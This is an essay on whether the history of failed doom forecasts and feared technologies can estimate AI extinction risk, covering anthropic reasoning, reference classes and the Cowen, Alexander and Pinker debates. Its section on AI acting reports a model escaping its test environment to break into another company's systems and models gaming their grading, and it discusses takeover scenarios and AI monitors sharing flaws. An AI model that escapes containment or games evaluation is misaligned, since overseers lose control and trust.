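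To illustrate with the volcano example, suppose a planet has existed for eleven ages and had one giant eruption, which its people survived. As before, only one population in ten survives each eruption. We can compare two possible chances of an eruption in each age, one in two and one in eleven.

1. The people are still there. At the higher rate, they had about a 1 in 720 chance of lasting eleven ages, compared with 39% at the lower rate. Survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1.
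2. They find one eruption in their past. Among planets that survive, this is about four times as likely at the higher rate.
3. Together, the two facts favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1.

An observer with no interest in survival would get the same answer from the eruption count alone. *Anthropic Shadow* emphasises the second step, and Thomas objects that it neglects the first. He also imagines a Martian watching the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen everyone on Earth die, while the people on Earth could not, but both know the same history and should draw the same conclusion about volcanoes.

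Humanity's survival is informative because nothing guaranteed it, although survivorship bias is real in other cases. Someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet from their long lives, because he would have found ten centenarians whatever its effect. He would have learned a great deal if he had chosen ten people on the diet in their youth and all of them had reached 100, and humanity's survival is evidence of this second kind.

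In the comments on Rose's post about the argument, also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), one reader compared a run of years without extinction to a run of days without rain. As either run continues, the estimated risk should gradually fall, though never to zero. Scott Alexander found the discussion helpful, but thought the shadow might still exist if there are many planets and one accepts some strange assumptions about which observers to count. The first reader doubted that anyone had defended the assumptions this would require.

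Thomas seems to have the better argument, and his view helps the sceptics, though only slightly when the yearly risk is small. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, 80 years of peace favour zero risk over a 1% yearly risk by 2.2 to 1, and if it counts for nothing, they favour neither. Whether survival counts matters far more when the risk is very high or the record very long. Thomas discusses an estimate in which humanity's 200,000 years of existence favour a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of about 1 in 14,000 by a million to one. But that record is evidence about asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers, because nuclear weapons and computers did not exist for nearly all of it.

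#### Disasters that leave survivors

Observation selection also hides only disasters that leave no observers, and a nuclear war would probably leave many. Another LessWrong post, *we've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, attributes past survival to luck but concedes that even an all-out nuclear war would probably not cause extinction. It cites estimates that such a war would kill about 70% of people. Commenters on *we live in the luckiest timeline* made the same objection. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving a nuclear war, the formula gives a distortion of less than 1%.

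The death toll from a nuclear war depends largely on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. In Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor doubts the models behind it. Smoke from burning oil wells did not rise as predicted in the 1991 Gulf War, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 dispersed faster than the models implied. But sunlight did warm the soot in the 2017 smoke and make it rise higher, which is an important part of the theory. In 2022 a team of climate and food researchers estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, which would still leave billions alive to record it.

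A sceptic can extend this point to technology in general. If inventions often caused disasters of every size, there should be records of some that killed a tenth of humanity, but no accident with a new technology has come close. The absence of such disasters is better evidence than humanity's survival alone, because they would have left survivors to record them.

The record of smaller disasters can inform estimates of extinction risk, but only if small and large disasters have similar causes. Astronomers can learn something about large asteroids by counting the craters of small ones. The equivalent for AI would be a series of steadily worsening accidents, but a deceptive system might not cause such a series.

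## Does AI belong with the earlier cases?

We can learn about large asteroids from small ones because both are rocks that hit planets. Reactors, famines and lighting cables can teach us about AI only if they are similar enough to it, and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about which similarities should count.

The English logician John Venn gave the example of John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Venn imagined that the island harms nine out of ten English people who live there but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both rates can be true at once, so a doctor would give Smith a 10% chance of benefiting if he classed him with the English, and a 90% chance if he classed him with the tuberculosis patients. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which arises because one event belongs to many classes with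 different base rates.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis in Madeira. If nobody has counted them, Reichenbach's followers hold that the doctor can't conclude anything from the figures for the two wider classes. Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (2019) that the doctor often can, but his solution assumes accurate figures for both wider classes. Nobody has such figures for most of the classes that AI might belong to, and the narrowest class contains only AI.

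Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also affects versions of the main rivals to the definition of probability as a share of cases, which people usually think is the only definition affected. These rivals include the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, so a columnist who calls his estimate a personal judgement still has to say why he treats AI like radio.

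Hájek suggests treating conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another, as the basic kind of probability. The chance of a catastrophe given only that AI is a new technology people fear may be tiny, while the chance given everything known about AI may be much higher, or lower still. Both estimates can be correct, but anyone deciding what to do about AI should want the one that uses everything known.

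### Four classes for one technology

| Class | Record | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feared technologies | None has killed most of humanity | Catastrophe is very unlikely |
| Predictions of human extinction | None has come true | Catastrophe is very unlikely, though nobody could have recorded a correct prediction |
| Hazards that their own builders warned of | Some caused disasters and others didn't | Serious harm is plausible |
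| Encounters between groups of unequal capability | The weaker group often lost its land or its self-government | Losing control is plausible, extinction less so |

Most columnists compare AI with earlier feared technologies. Mueller prefers to compare warnings about AI with failed predictions of doom, but many of his examples are about war, not extinction. For instance, he quotes the historian Arnold Toynbee, who expected wars to keep getting more intense after the Second World War. If Mueller counted only literal predictions of extinction, he would have far fewer examples, and a good part of them would be religious prophecies.

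Warnings from the people who build a technology have a more worrying record. On 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets argued against launching in cold weather, because rubber seals might fail. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart the next day, killing seven people. But in 1974, a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that moved genes between organisms, because they could create a dangerous microbe. They agreed on safety rules the following year, no epidemic followed, and governments later relaxed the rules. Nobody has compiled a full list of such warnings, and Challenger is famous partly because the engineers were right, so these cases don't provide a usable base rate, but they do suggest that builders' warnings deserve investigation.

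The class of unequal encounters comes from the history of conquest. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay on AI companies' strategies, recalls that people outside Europe learned in the nineteenth century what it meant to face industrialised opponents without industry of their own. Settlers and the diseases they brought killed most of the Indigenous people in large parts of the Americas and Australia. Most people in India survived British rule but went without self-government for generations. Japan industrialised fast enough to stay independent, and Ethiopia stayed independent by defeating an Italian army in 1896.

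The essay applies this comparison to people with AI and people without it. Applying it to people and machines requires assuming that AI will have aims of its own, which is the second step of the warning. Columnists who class AI with radio assume the opposite, that it will remain a tool. Someone who accepts encounters between societies as the right comparison could still be optimistic, because such encounters have arguably become more peaceful as technology has advanced, and that trend could extend to very advanced machines.

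Averaging the classes doesn't get rid of the disagreement. Take someone who is 90% sure that AI belongs with the feared technologies, for which she puts the risk at 0.1%. She gives the other 10% to unequal encounters, for which she puts it at 20%. Her overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

Nearly all of that probability comes from the class she thinks is probably wrong. To get below 0.2%, the level at which the cheap precaution was worth taking, she would have to be about 99.5% sure that AI belongs with the feared technologies. The 20% is invented, and a lower figure would reduce the confidence she needs. But a columnist who relies on the history of technology panics has to be very confident that it applies to AI.

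### The quarrel over the "outside view"

The councillor who ignored the builder's plans and looked up twenty similar buildings was taking what psychologists call the outside view. An inside view would start from the plans.

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, were already arguing about outside views of AI on a mailing list for futurists in October 2005. Yudkowsky wrote that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought an outside view needed cases close to independent draws from a single source, like repeated rolls of one die. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that looser comparisons are useful too. He suggested using every case in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it, a class that AI would certainly fit. Researchers could count how often those events happened and how long they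 took, then adjust for other features of the predictions. Later in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky objected that if a class isn't immediately obvious, people can't make one up and call it an outside view.

Hanson's proposal is better than the columnists' lists because a researcher could choose the cases without knowing how they ended. The result would still depend on who decided which events were unprecedented. Both the atomic bomb and the predicted Second Coming would probably qualify.

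Yudkowsky mocked the careless use of outside views in *The Outside View's Domain*, a parable based on Plato's *Phaedo*. In Plato's dialogue, Socrates argues that life must come from death as waking comes from sleep, so souls survive. In the parable, the philosopher insists that outside views always beat inside ones and that death is obviously like sleep. He can cite a strong track record, since nearly everyone who has gone to sleep has woken up.

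In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky gave the name "reference class tennis" to arguments in which each side picks a different reference class. One side uses a class of beliefs that never came true. Another uses Hanson's class of jumps in economic growth, which includes the arrival of farming and of industry, and predicts another enormous jump. Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works well for predicting how long Christmas shopping will take, because this year's shopping differs from a dozen past cases no more than they differ from each other. For forecasts decades ahead, he thinks picking one class out of a hundred amounts to assuming the conclusion.

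The columnists' examples do badly on the Christmas test. Rotting paper, a software date fault and mass starvation have so little in common that AI may differ from each of them no more than they differ from one another. That is a poor reason to add AI to the class, because it suggests that the examples share nothing except that somebody was frightened of them.

Hanson's worry is reasonable, though, because people nearly always think their own case is exceptional, as investors did during the dotcom boom. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI in 2008, Yudkowsky defended what he called a "weak inside view", in which people who understand the causes of something new can predict roughly what it will do but not exactly when. By that standard, nobody should put much trust in a precise date for superintelligence.

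Hanson's outside view has had trouble too. According to notes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's future, he thought the AI boom looked no different from earlier ones and that AI was probably at least a century away. It is too early to judge his timeline, but none of the earlier booms produced a machine that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants people to stop using the term "outside view". In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists things he has heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias and feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, which has good evidence behind it, but he guesses that only about 20% of current uses involve a reference class. He thinks people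 use that method's good reputation to make their intuitions seem more credible. He also says the outside view would work much better if AI had taken off many times before, whereas people often claim that everyone must rely on outside views because nobody has seen it happen.

Kokotajlo would let people keep using all these methods if they named the one they were using. Some readers thought banning the term "outside view" went too far, and that telling people they rely on outside views too much would be enough. His list still helps sort the columnists' arguments. McGarry's comparison with radio is what Kokotajlo calls an analogy, which requires fewer cases and less resemblance than a reference class does. Rejecting the warning because it resembles science fiction is an example of what he calls the anti-weirdness heuristic. Both methods can be sensible, but they don't provide a base rate.

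*The Outside View isn't magic* says that one way to end reference class tennis is to find a model with enough variables and data to make the outside view unnecessary. Nobody has such a model of AI catastrophe, but writers concerned about AI risk have proposed five variables that earlier technologies shared only in part or not at all.

### Five proposed differences

Every new technology differs from the old ones, mostly in ways that don't matter. A difference between AI and earlier technologies matters to this argument only if it changes the chance of a catastrophe or the chance that people could stop one.

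#### AI can act

An AI system can take a goal and choose a long series of steps towards it, whereas boilers and printing presses do nothing unless someone operates them. When CNN asked Coxon how people might die out, he gave the example of the OpenAI model that left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks CNN should have asked its interviewee whether he had any other evidence. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. OpenAI's staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball objects to reports that the model had "gone rogue" because they draw attention away from OpenAI.

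Mitchell is right about the carelessness, and the break-in was not a small version of extinction. Carelessness also killed people on New York's lighting wires, but those wires stayed where crews had strung them. The OpenAI model reached another company's computers by steps that its engineers had not chosen and had told it not to take. An off switch is also less reassuring if it works only when somebody is watching, as Wiener pointed out in 1960.

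In their 2026 safety reports, developers described other behaviour of this kind, such as models occasionally trying to game how they were graded in training. Most of the incidents were brief, and many appeared in tests designed to provoke them. They are evidence that a system can pursue something its makers did not intend, but much weaker evidence that it would seek power.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, contains the blunter objection that a machine "wants nothing". That may be true, but a chess program wins games without wanting anything. This ability to achieve a goal is the clearest difference between AI and the technologies on the columnists' lists.

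#### The harm is irreversible

A society can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone or makes it lose control for good. Sceptics have a good reply that irreversibility makes a catastrophe worse but not more likely, and the billion deaths Ehrlich predicted would have been irreversible too.

The irreversibility of an AI catastrophe indirectly affects its probability, because people made most earlier technologies safe by correcting failures, and they could not correct a fatal one. A sceptic therefore has to explain what would prevent the first one. According to Robbins, Steven Pinker answers that AI could not do without people because it relies on them to make chips and generate electricity. Scott Alexander replies that people will hand control of these over to AI.

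Pinker's point is strong today, because a system that killed everyone this year would soon lose its own power supply. But this protection lasts only as long as factories and power stations need people to run them. In "AI 2027", the scenario Alexander helped write, the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it kills anyone. Readers can doubt that robots will manage this by 2030, but seeing robots run a chip factory could change their minds.

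#### The builders give the warning

Lighting companies told New Yorkers that their cables were perfectly safe, whereas many people who build AI say it is dangerous. Of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that it destroys humanity between 10% and 50%, Yoshua Bengio has warned of a "catastrophic impact", and Yann LeCun isn't worried.

The best evidence of what researchers in general think is the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at big AI conferences. A majority put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% said AI safety research should have a higher priority, as Alexander reports.

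Ball doubts that such people know more than anyone else about what AI will do to the world. He says that Hinton's claims about machine consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and that drug developers are just as dismayed when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Nobody on television asked how Hubinger arrived at his 10%. In his later essay for Prospect, Ball complains that journalists assume the people making the technology must know best, and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

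This is a good objection to deference. Ehrlich's case shows that a distinguished career in one science can be of little help in forecasting what society will do. Marcus more usefully separates what Coxon was in a position to know, such as what his colleagues thought, from the parts of his thread that were speculation. The text under the headline of Ball's September column makes the stronger claim that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, but Ball's examples don't establish this.

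The survey has its own weaknesses. In a similar 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, those asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment gave a median of 5%. Others were asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely to happen in one particular way than to happen at all, so the answers are rough impressions at best.

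Some insiders also worried about AI before they joined the industry. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. This makes it harder to say that working at an AI company created his fear, but it also means that his fear did not begin with anything he saw there. The builders' warnings carry the most weight when they rest on observations that outsiders can't easily make, such as how models behave in tests before release, and the least when they give a probability of human extinction.

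#### AI works in every field

A flaw in a medical device harms patients, whereas a flaw in a general AI system could appear in hospitals, banks and armies at once. Sceptics reply that electricity and computers also spread into every field without causing civilisation to collapse. Lind argues similarly that there is no single AI, only many tools. Companies with different systems may also make different mistakes.

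The reply rebuts the claim that a technology is dangerous simply because it is general. But insurers and engineers made electricity safer, whereas AI developers increasingly use AI systems to write code, test other AI systems and watch for misbehaviour. If those systems have the same flaw as the ones they check, they may miss it. Nobody knows how often this would happen, but using people or very different systems for some of the checks would make it less likely.

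#### Change is fast

In *The Boring Truth About AI*, published by Project Syndicate in April 2024, Amar Bhidé argued that experts who compare AI with nuclear annihilation ignore how technologies develop. Steam engines, aeroplanes, antibiotics and mRNA vaccines all evolved through a long process that involved huge numbers of people and that nobody could direct from above. He thought AI was more like telephony or vaccines than like nuclear weapons.

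His history is mostly right, but slow development can end in sudden use. Scientists worked on mRNA vaccines for decades, but companies then took less than a year to go from a published virus genome to the first authorised Covid vaccine. The history of technology also includes nuclear weapons. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs.

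AI has also advanced faster since Bhidé wrote than "boring" suggests. *Contra Scott on SURA* contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. According to Williams, the research organisation METR found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up.

Benchmark scores can rise much faster than hospitals or governments change how they work, so Bhidé may still be right about the economy. Williams, who shares many of the sceptics' doubts, thinks their best arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale. If the same change came more slowly, people would have more time to correct mistakes, but that would help only with mistakes they could see.

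### Pinker and Alexander

The longest recent argument between a sceptic and a risk-concerned writer might have been the place to test the historical comparison. Pinker had already brought up history in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he used Y2K as an example of an exaggerated technological fear. In a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen posted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker accused people who discuss the threat from AI of ignoring evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI, sociology and the history of technology. He was at least as critical of their method, saying that they start with a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones.

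On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in his open letter, writing that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead of an audience's vote. He also argued that the doomers treat intelligence as an amount of power that can keep growing from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

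Alexander replied on 6 October. He said his argument needed only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He also reviewed Pinker's record.

| Year | Pinker's doubt, as Alexander reports it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI was unlikely to get much more intelligent than it was around the time of GPT-2 | Each later generation was more capable |
| 2022 | Larger models would probably go on failing at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two | GPT-4 could do them |
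| 2023 | "I doubt it will improve exponentially" | By 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem |

Alexander also said that general intelligence is not unique to humans. Researchers have found that rats, primates and birds that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. The AI systems that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

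The record counts strongly against Pinker's predictions about AI progress. But an opponent chose these examples, so they are selective in the same way as the columnists' lists of failed doomsayers. They also concern only the first step of the warning. Pinker's point about experiments still stands, because even a very intelligent system may have to wait weeks for cells to grow in a dish.

Pinker answered at length on 23 November, beginning with a forecast from the other side. In one ending of "AI 2027", published in April 2025, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills nearly everyone within hours. Pinker pointed out that 2027, which the forecasters had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away, though he acknowledged that their median dates were somewhat later.

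His point is fair as a warning against dated scenarios, but "AI 2027" hasn't failed yet. 2027 had not begun, and the scenario places the deaths three years later. Even the most likely year can be unlikely. If 2027 had a 20% chance and every other year had less, there would still be an 80% chance that the forecast year was wrong. I. J. Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century is the clearer failure among people who feared superintelligence. But Kokotajlo described in 2021 how he expected AI to develop over the next five years, and Williams thinks that scenario was surprisingly accurate. People on both sides have made bad forecasts, so selective quotation could make either side look foolish.

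Past false alarms seem to have had little to do with the quarrel. Robbins, assessing it on 27 November, found that both men think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it without banning it. Robbins lists disputes about what intelligence is, whether a machine can have goals its builders did not intend, whether AI could do without people, whether it can suffer, and whether odds of extinction are more than "moods with decimal points", as Pinker calls them. The list includes no earlier technology panic. The same day, Michael Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduced a podcast with Pinker by asking whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what superintelligence means and where the odds come from. A columnist who relies only on the history of panics cannot answer these questions about AI.

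### Forecasters who start from base rates

The Forecasting Research Institute studied this disagreement in a 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk and had them work through each other's arguments. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, relied heavily on base rates, arguing that extinction is rare and that large changes usually take longer than enthusiasts expect. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, thought that machines more capable than people would make that record a poor guide. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% in the concerned group. Neither group had moved much. The best short-term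 test they could agree on was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on questions about politics and economics that settle within months or a few years and have plentiful base rates. They have done worse on AI. Williams notes that in the 2022 tournament they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. These misses show that people with an excellent record of using base rates can misjudge a technology that changes faster than the cases they learned from, though they don't show that 0.12% is too low.

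The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. This question covered more kinds of harm as well as more time, so the answers aren't directly comparable with the forecasts for 2100. Even so, the sceptics in this study did not think the history of false alarms made AI safe, and mostly thought that any danger would come later.

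## The argument that nobody can predict new technologies

The superforecasters and the AI experts disagreed widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but both groups thought they could estimate it. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks nobody can estimate it. He made the case in March 2023 in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, an essay on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. The Free Press reprinted the essay in early May and wondered in its introduction whether Geoffrey Hinton would turn out to be wrong, like the people who thought typewriters would ruin romance.

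Cowen expects AI to upend most people's lives, for better and worse. He thinks Americans are badly prepared because nearly all of them have lived without radical technological change, in a bubble "outside of history". His main example of such change is printing, which helped to bring about modern science and, he suggests, the wars of religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea what printing would lead to.

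1. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire, printing or fossil fuels.
2. AI is a change of the same kind, so nobody can foresee its long-run effects either.
3. Every specific prediction about AI, including extinction, is therefore a distant possibility and deserves little weight.
4. Societies gained from going ahead with the earlier technologies, and they can't stand still now anyway.
5. So people should "take the plunge".

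A columnist who uses the base-rate argument claims that AI doom is improbable because earlier forecasts of doom failed. Cowen claims instead that nobody knows how likely it is. His reasoning doesn't depend on earlier forecasts of doom, and it counts equally against people who predict that AI will turn out well. He does appeal to the historical record in step 4, but to its useful inventions rather than its failed forecasts.

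Early in the essay, Cowen writes that the good from AI "will considerably outweigh the bad", but he can't know that if, as he argues, nobody can foresee AI's effects.

He also gives a reason to distrust pessimists in particular. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so people who imagine the future from scratch find it easier to describe how everything ends than how it keeps working. The longer they argue, the gloomier they get. This is a plausible explanation of how someone could talk themselves into despair, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

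### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander thought people had made the same mistake for years about when advanced AI would arrive, treating "nobody knows when" as "not soon".

He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was about to happen, but that uncertainty wouldn't lead anyone to conclude that the ship was safe.

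If someone seeks reassurance by listing what the aliens might want and treating each possibility as equally likely, the chance of death depends on how finely they divide the list. The list might have nine harmless possibilities, such as studying people, converting them, or buying some uranium and leaving, and one in which the aliens kill everyone. That makes the chance of death one in ten, but combining the harmless possibilities into one would make it one in two.

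| How the person divides the list | Harmless entries | Fatal entries | Apparent chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for each broad possibility | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Ten versions of each harmless possibility | 90 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Ten versions of the fatal possibility | 9 | 10 | 53% |

Nobody has learned anything about the ship between one row and the next. Ignorance can produce almost any figure this way, so it makes neither the harmless outcome nor the fatal one likely.

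Every specific scenario can be distant, as Cowen says, while the total chance of catastrophe is still high. If AI could turn out in a hundred different ways, each with a 1% chance, and people die or permanently lose control in thirty of them, the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Cowen doesn't estimate the combined chance of the catastrophic scenarios.

Alexander's own rule has a similar flaw. He says a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone totally uncertain about AI would then give 50% each to the claims that it kills everyone, that it makes everyone rich, and that it changes very little. At most one of these can happen, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 150%.

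Alexander uses the rule to press Cowen for a number, not to set his own estimate, which was 33% at the time. The demand is fair, because anyone whose estimate is far below half must have a reason besides uncertainty, and Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%.

Cowen could reply that no number is appropriate. Economists have long separated risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. *On ambiguity* (Dillow, 2026) traces this distinction to Frank Knight's work in 1921. But if AI is a case of uncertainty, Cowen can't call doom "distant", since that is a rough statement of the odds. Unknown odds also tend to make people more cautious. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg reported that, in a straw poll, his friends preferred to bet on a bag of coloured balls when they knew the mixture.

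The mathematician Timothy Gowers starts from the same ignorance but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he doesn't know how worried to be and the stakes are very high. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. But the 0.1% is hypothetical, and someone that uncertain about the danger can't be sure that mathematicians would reduce it at all.

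### Getting the outline right and the details wrong

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to Cowen almost line by line. Mowshowitz agrees with Cowen about nearly every other technology and was happy for people to use the AI systems of early 2023. But he doesn't think a machine more intelligent than people is just another tool.

He also thinks people can predict a great change in outline. Early in the Industrial Revolution, someone who knew nothing about the factories could have said that whoever mastered industry would dominate whoever didn't. His equally broad prediction about AI is that if something is smarter and faster than people, can copy itself and has a goal, it will probably end up in control, whichever route it takes.

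This is a good answer to the claim that every specific scenario is unlikely, because Mowshowitz doesn't rely on one. But the prediction about industry is easy to make in hindsight, and he names nobody who made it at the time.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that nobody knows what a machine would have to do to build something smarter than people, so there is no rational basis for worrying about it. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) objected that this reasoning would rule out concern about any technology that doesn't exist yet, including the concern in Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which warned that atomic bombs might be possible.

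Einstein's 1939 letter suggested that an atomic bomb might be too heavy for an aeroplane and would then have to be brought into port by ship. He was right that the bomb could be built, but six years later American bombers dropped two from the air. No physicist in 1939 could have known that armies would then go eighty years without using another. People can sometimes foresee what a technology will be able to do, even when they have little idea how societies will respond to it.

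Cowen partly concedes this, since he says people can predict the short term, "albeit imperfectly". Luther's protest came more than sixty years after Gutenberg's Bible, whereas Coxon was warning about the next few years. Cowen's argument is therefore weakest against forecasts of what AI systems will soon be able to do. It is stronger against forecasts of how governments, companies and the public will react, and any argument that a dangerous system would lead to extinction relies on some of those forecasts.

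Mowshowitz also tries to turn Cowen's agnosticism against him. If people really know nothing about what a superintelligence would do with the world, he says, they should notice that most possible arrangements of matter have no value to anyone. But developers train an AI on human writing and test the result, rather than picking one at random from every possible mind. Their methods may not be good enough, but counting arrangements of matter can't show that.

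### Long arguments and unknown costs

Cowen is right that detailed predictions are less likely than they sound. He mocks the "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". If each of nine steps is 80% likely to be true, given the steps before it, the whole argument has only a 13% chance of being true. At 60% per step, the chance falls to 1%. A reader who finds every step convincing can easily miss how much doubt has built up.

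The same calculation weakens a short argument less. The four steps of the basic AI warning, at 60% each, also multiply to 13%. This is the chance of only one route to disaster, so any other routes would add to the total.

Cowen is also right that nobody can foresee what would be lost by stopping a new technology. A ruler who banned the printing press in 1460 would not have known that he was giving up modern science. He thinks the calm of recent decades is ending whatever people do about AI, so they cannot choose "ongoing stasis." AI might also help with other threats to humanity. Anyone who assumes that a long pause would be safe needs to answer these points.

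But if people can't foresee the results of going ahead or of stopping, their ignorance isn't a reason to prefer either. Cowen chooses between them by making more forecasts, such as that AI could prolong American power and that countries won't agree to slow down. These may be good forecasts, but he can't consistently make them and also hold that nobody can see where AI is taking the world.

Cowen imagines a reader asking him whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answers that everyone is leaving the ground anyway. Mowshowitz says that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on the plane first. Their positions are closer than they sound, because Cowen supports research on making AI do what people want and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

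#### Hume's advice

An entrant in an Open Philanthropy essay contest defended Cowen as an empiricist, someone who thinks knowledge comes from experience. The entrant relied on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that people learn what causes what by observation, never by reasoning alone. On this view, a long chain of reasoning about what a superintelligence would do has very little to support it, because nobody has observed one.

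Hume was also a historian. In more than 3,000 pages on England, he repeatedly showed that events that looked like one person's doing had depended on circumstances nobody at the time understood. On this view, the future of AI could depend as much on Taiwan or American politics as on the technology.

The entrant concludes, more modestly than Cowen, that people should widen their range of estimates, trust tests of real systems more than theory, and still work on safety. This is good advice, and it has become easier to follow since 2023 because developers have now seen AI systems break into other companies' computers. An empiricist has to count those break-ins as evidence for concern and the years of mostly harmless use as evidence against it.

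Hume's approach has the same limit as trial and error, because people can't learn from a disaster that kills them all. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence behaving well, so his approach supports optimists no more than pessimists.

### Cowen's own predictions

Cowen has continued to make confident forecasts. In an EconTalk episode published by the Hoover Institution (2026), he said it was very hard to predict where new jobs would come from. He joked that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have guessed that people would become podcasters. But he said "Absolutely not" when he turned to whether AI would cause mass unemployment. In May he told a conference in New York that "AI will not bring mass unemployment", according to Fortune (2026). That summer, he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI.

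He said on EconTalk that he is surer about some things than others because economists have fairly good models of prices and trade, but nobody has good models of politics. His biggest worry is therefore that AI will make government worse in ways that are hard to predict. This is reasonable, but it is no longer radical agnosticism, because he is judging forecasts by the models behind them. People who warn about AI can ask him to judge their forecasts the same way.

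Soon after the essay, Cowen (2023) posted *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, a summary of an interview in which he said that people worried about AI needed to make a more convincing case and challenged them to produce a mathematical model of the danger. Asking for a better argument would be pointless if the future were beyond all prediction, so he came close to accepting that some prediction is possible.

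In August 2026 Cowen tried a different test. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) urges people who fear AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if share prices crash. Few of them do, and Cowen suspects that, deep down, they sense that "it really won't be that bad after all".

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replied that most of the investment advice he had heard from people worried about AI was to buy. They expect AI to transform the economy and think it might then kill everyone, but only the first belief helps an investor much. He admitted it was a little embarrassing that their view looks so much like optimism.

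A put option helps its owner only if the market crashes while there is still time to spend the payout. Cowen thinks most of the bad scenarios would include such a period. He may be right, but this is a prediction about how an AI disaster would unfold, which is inconsistent with his claim that nobody can foresee one.

### Ignorance and very low estimates

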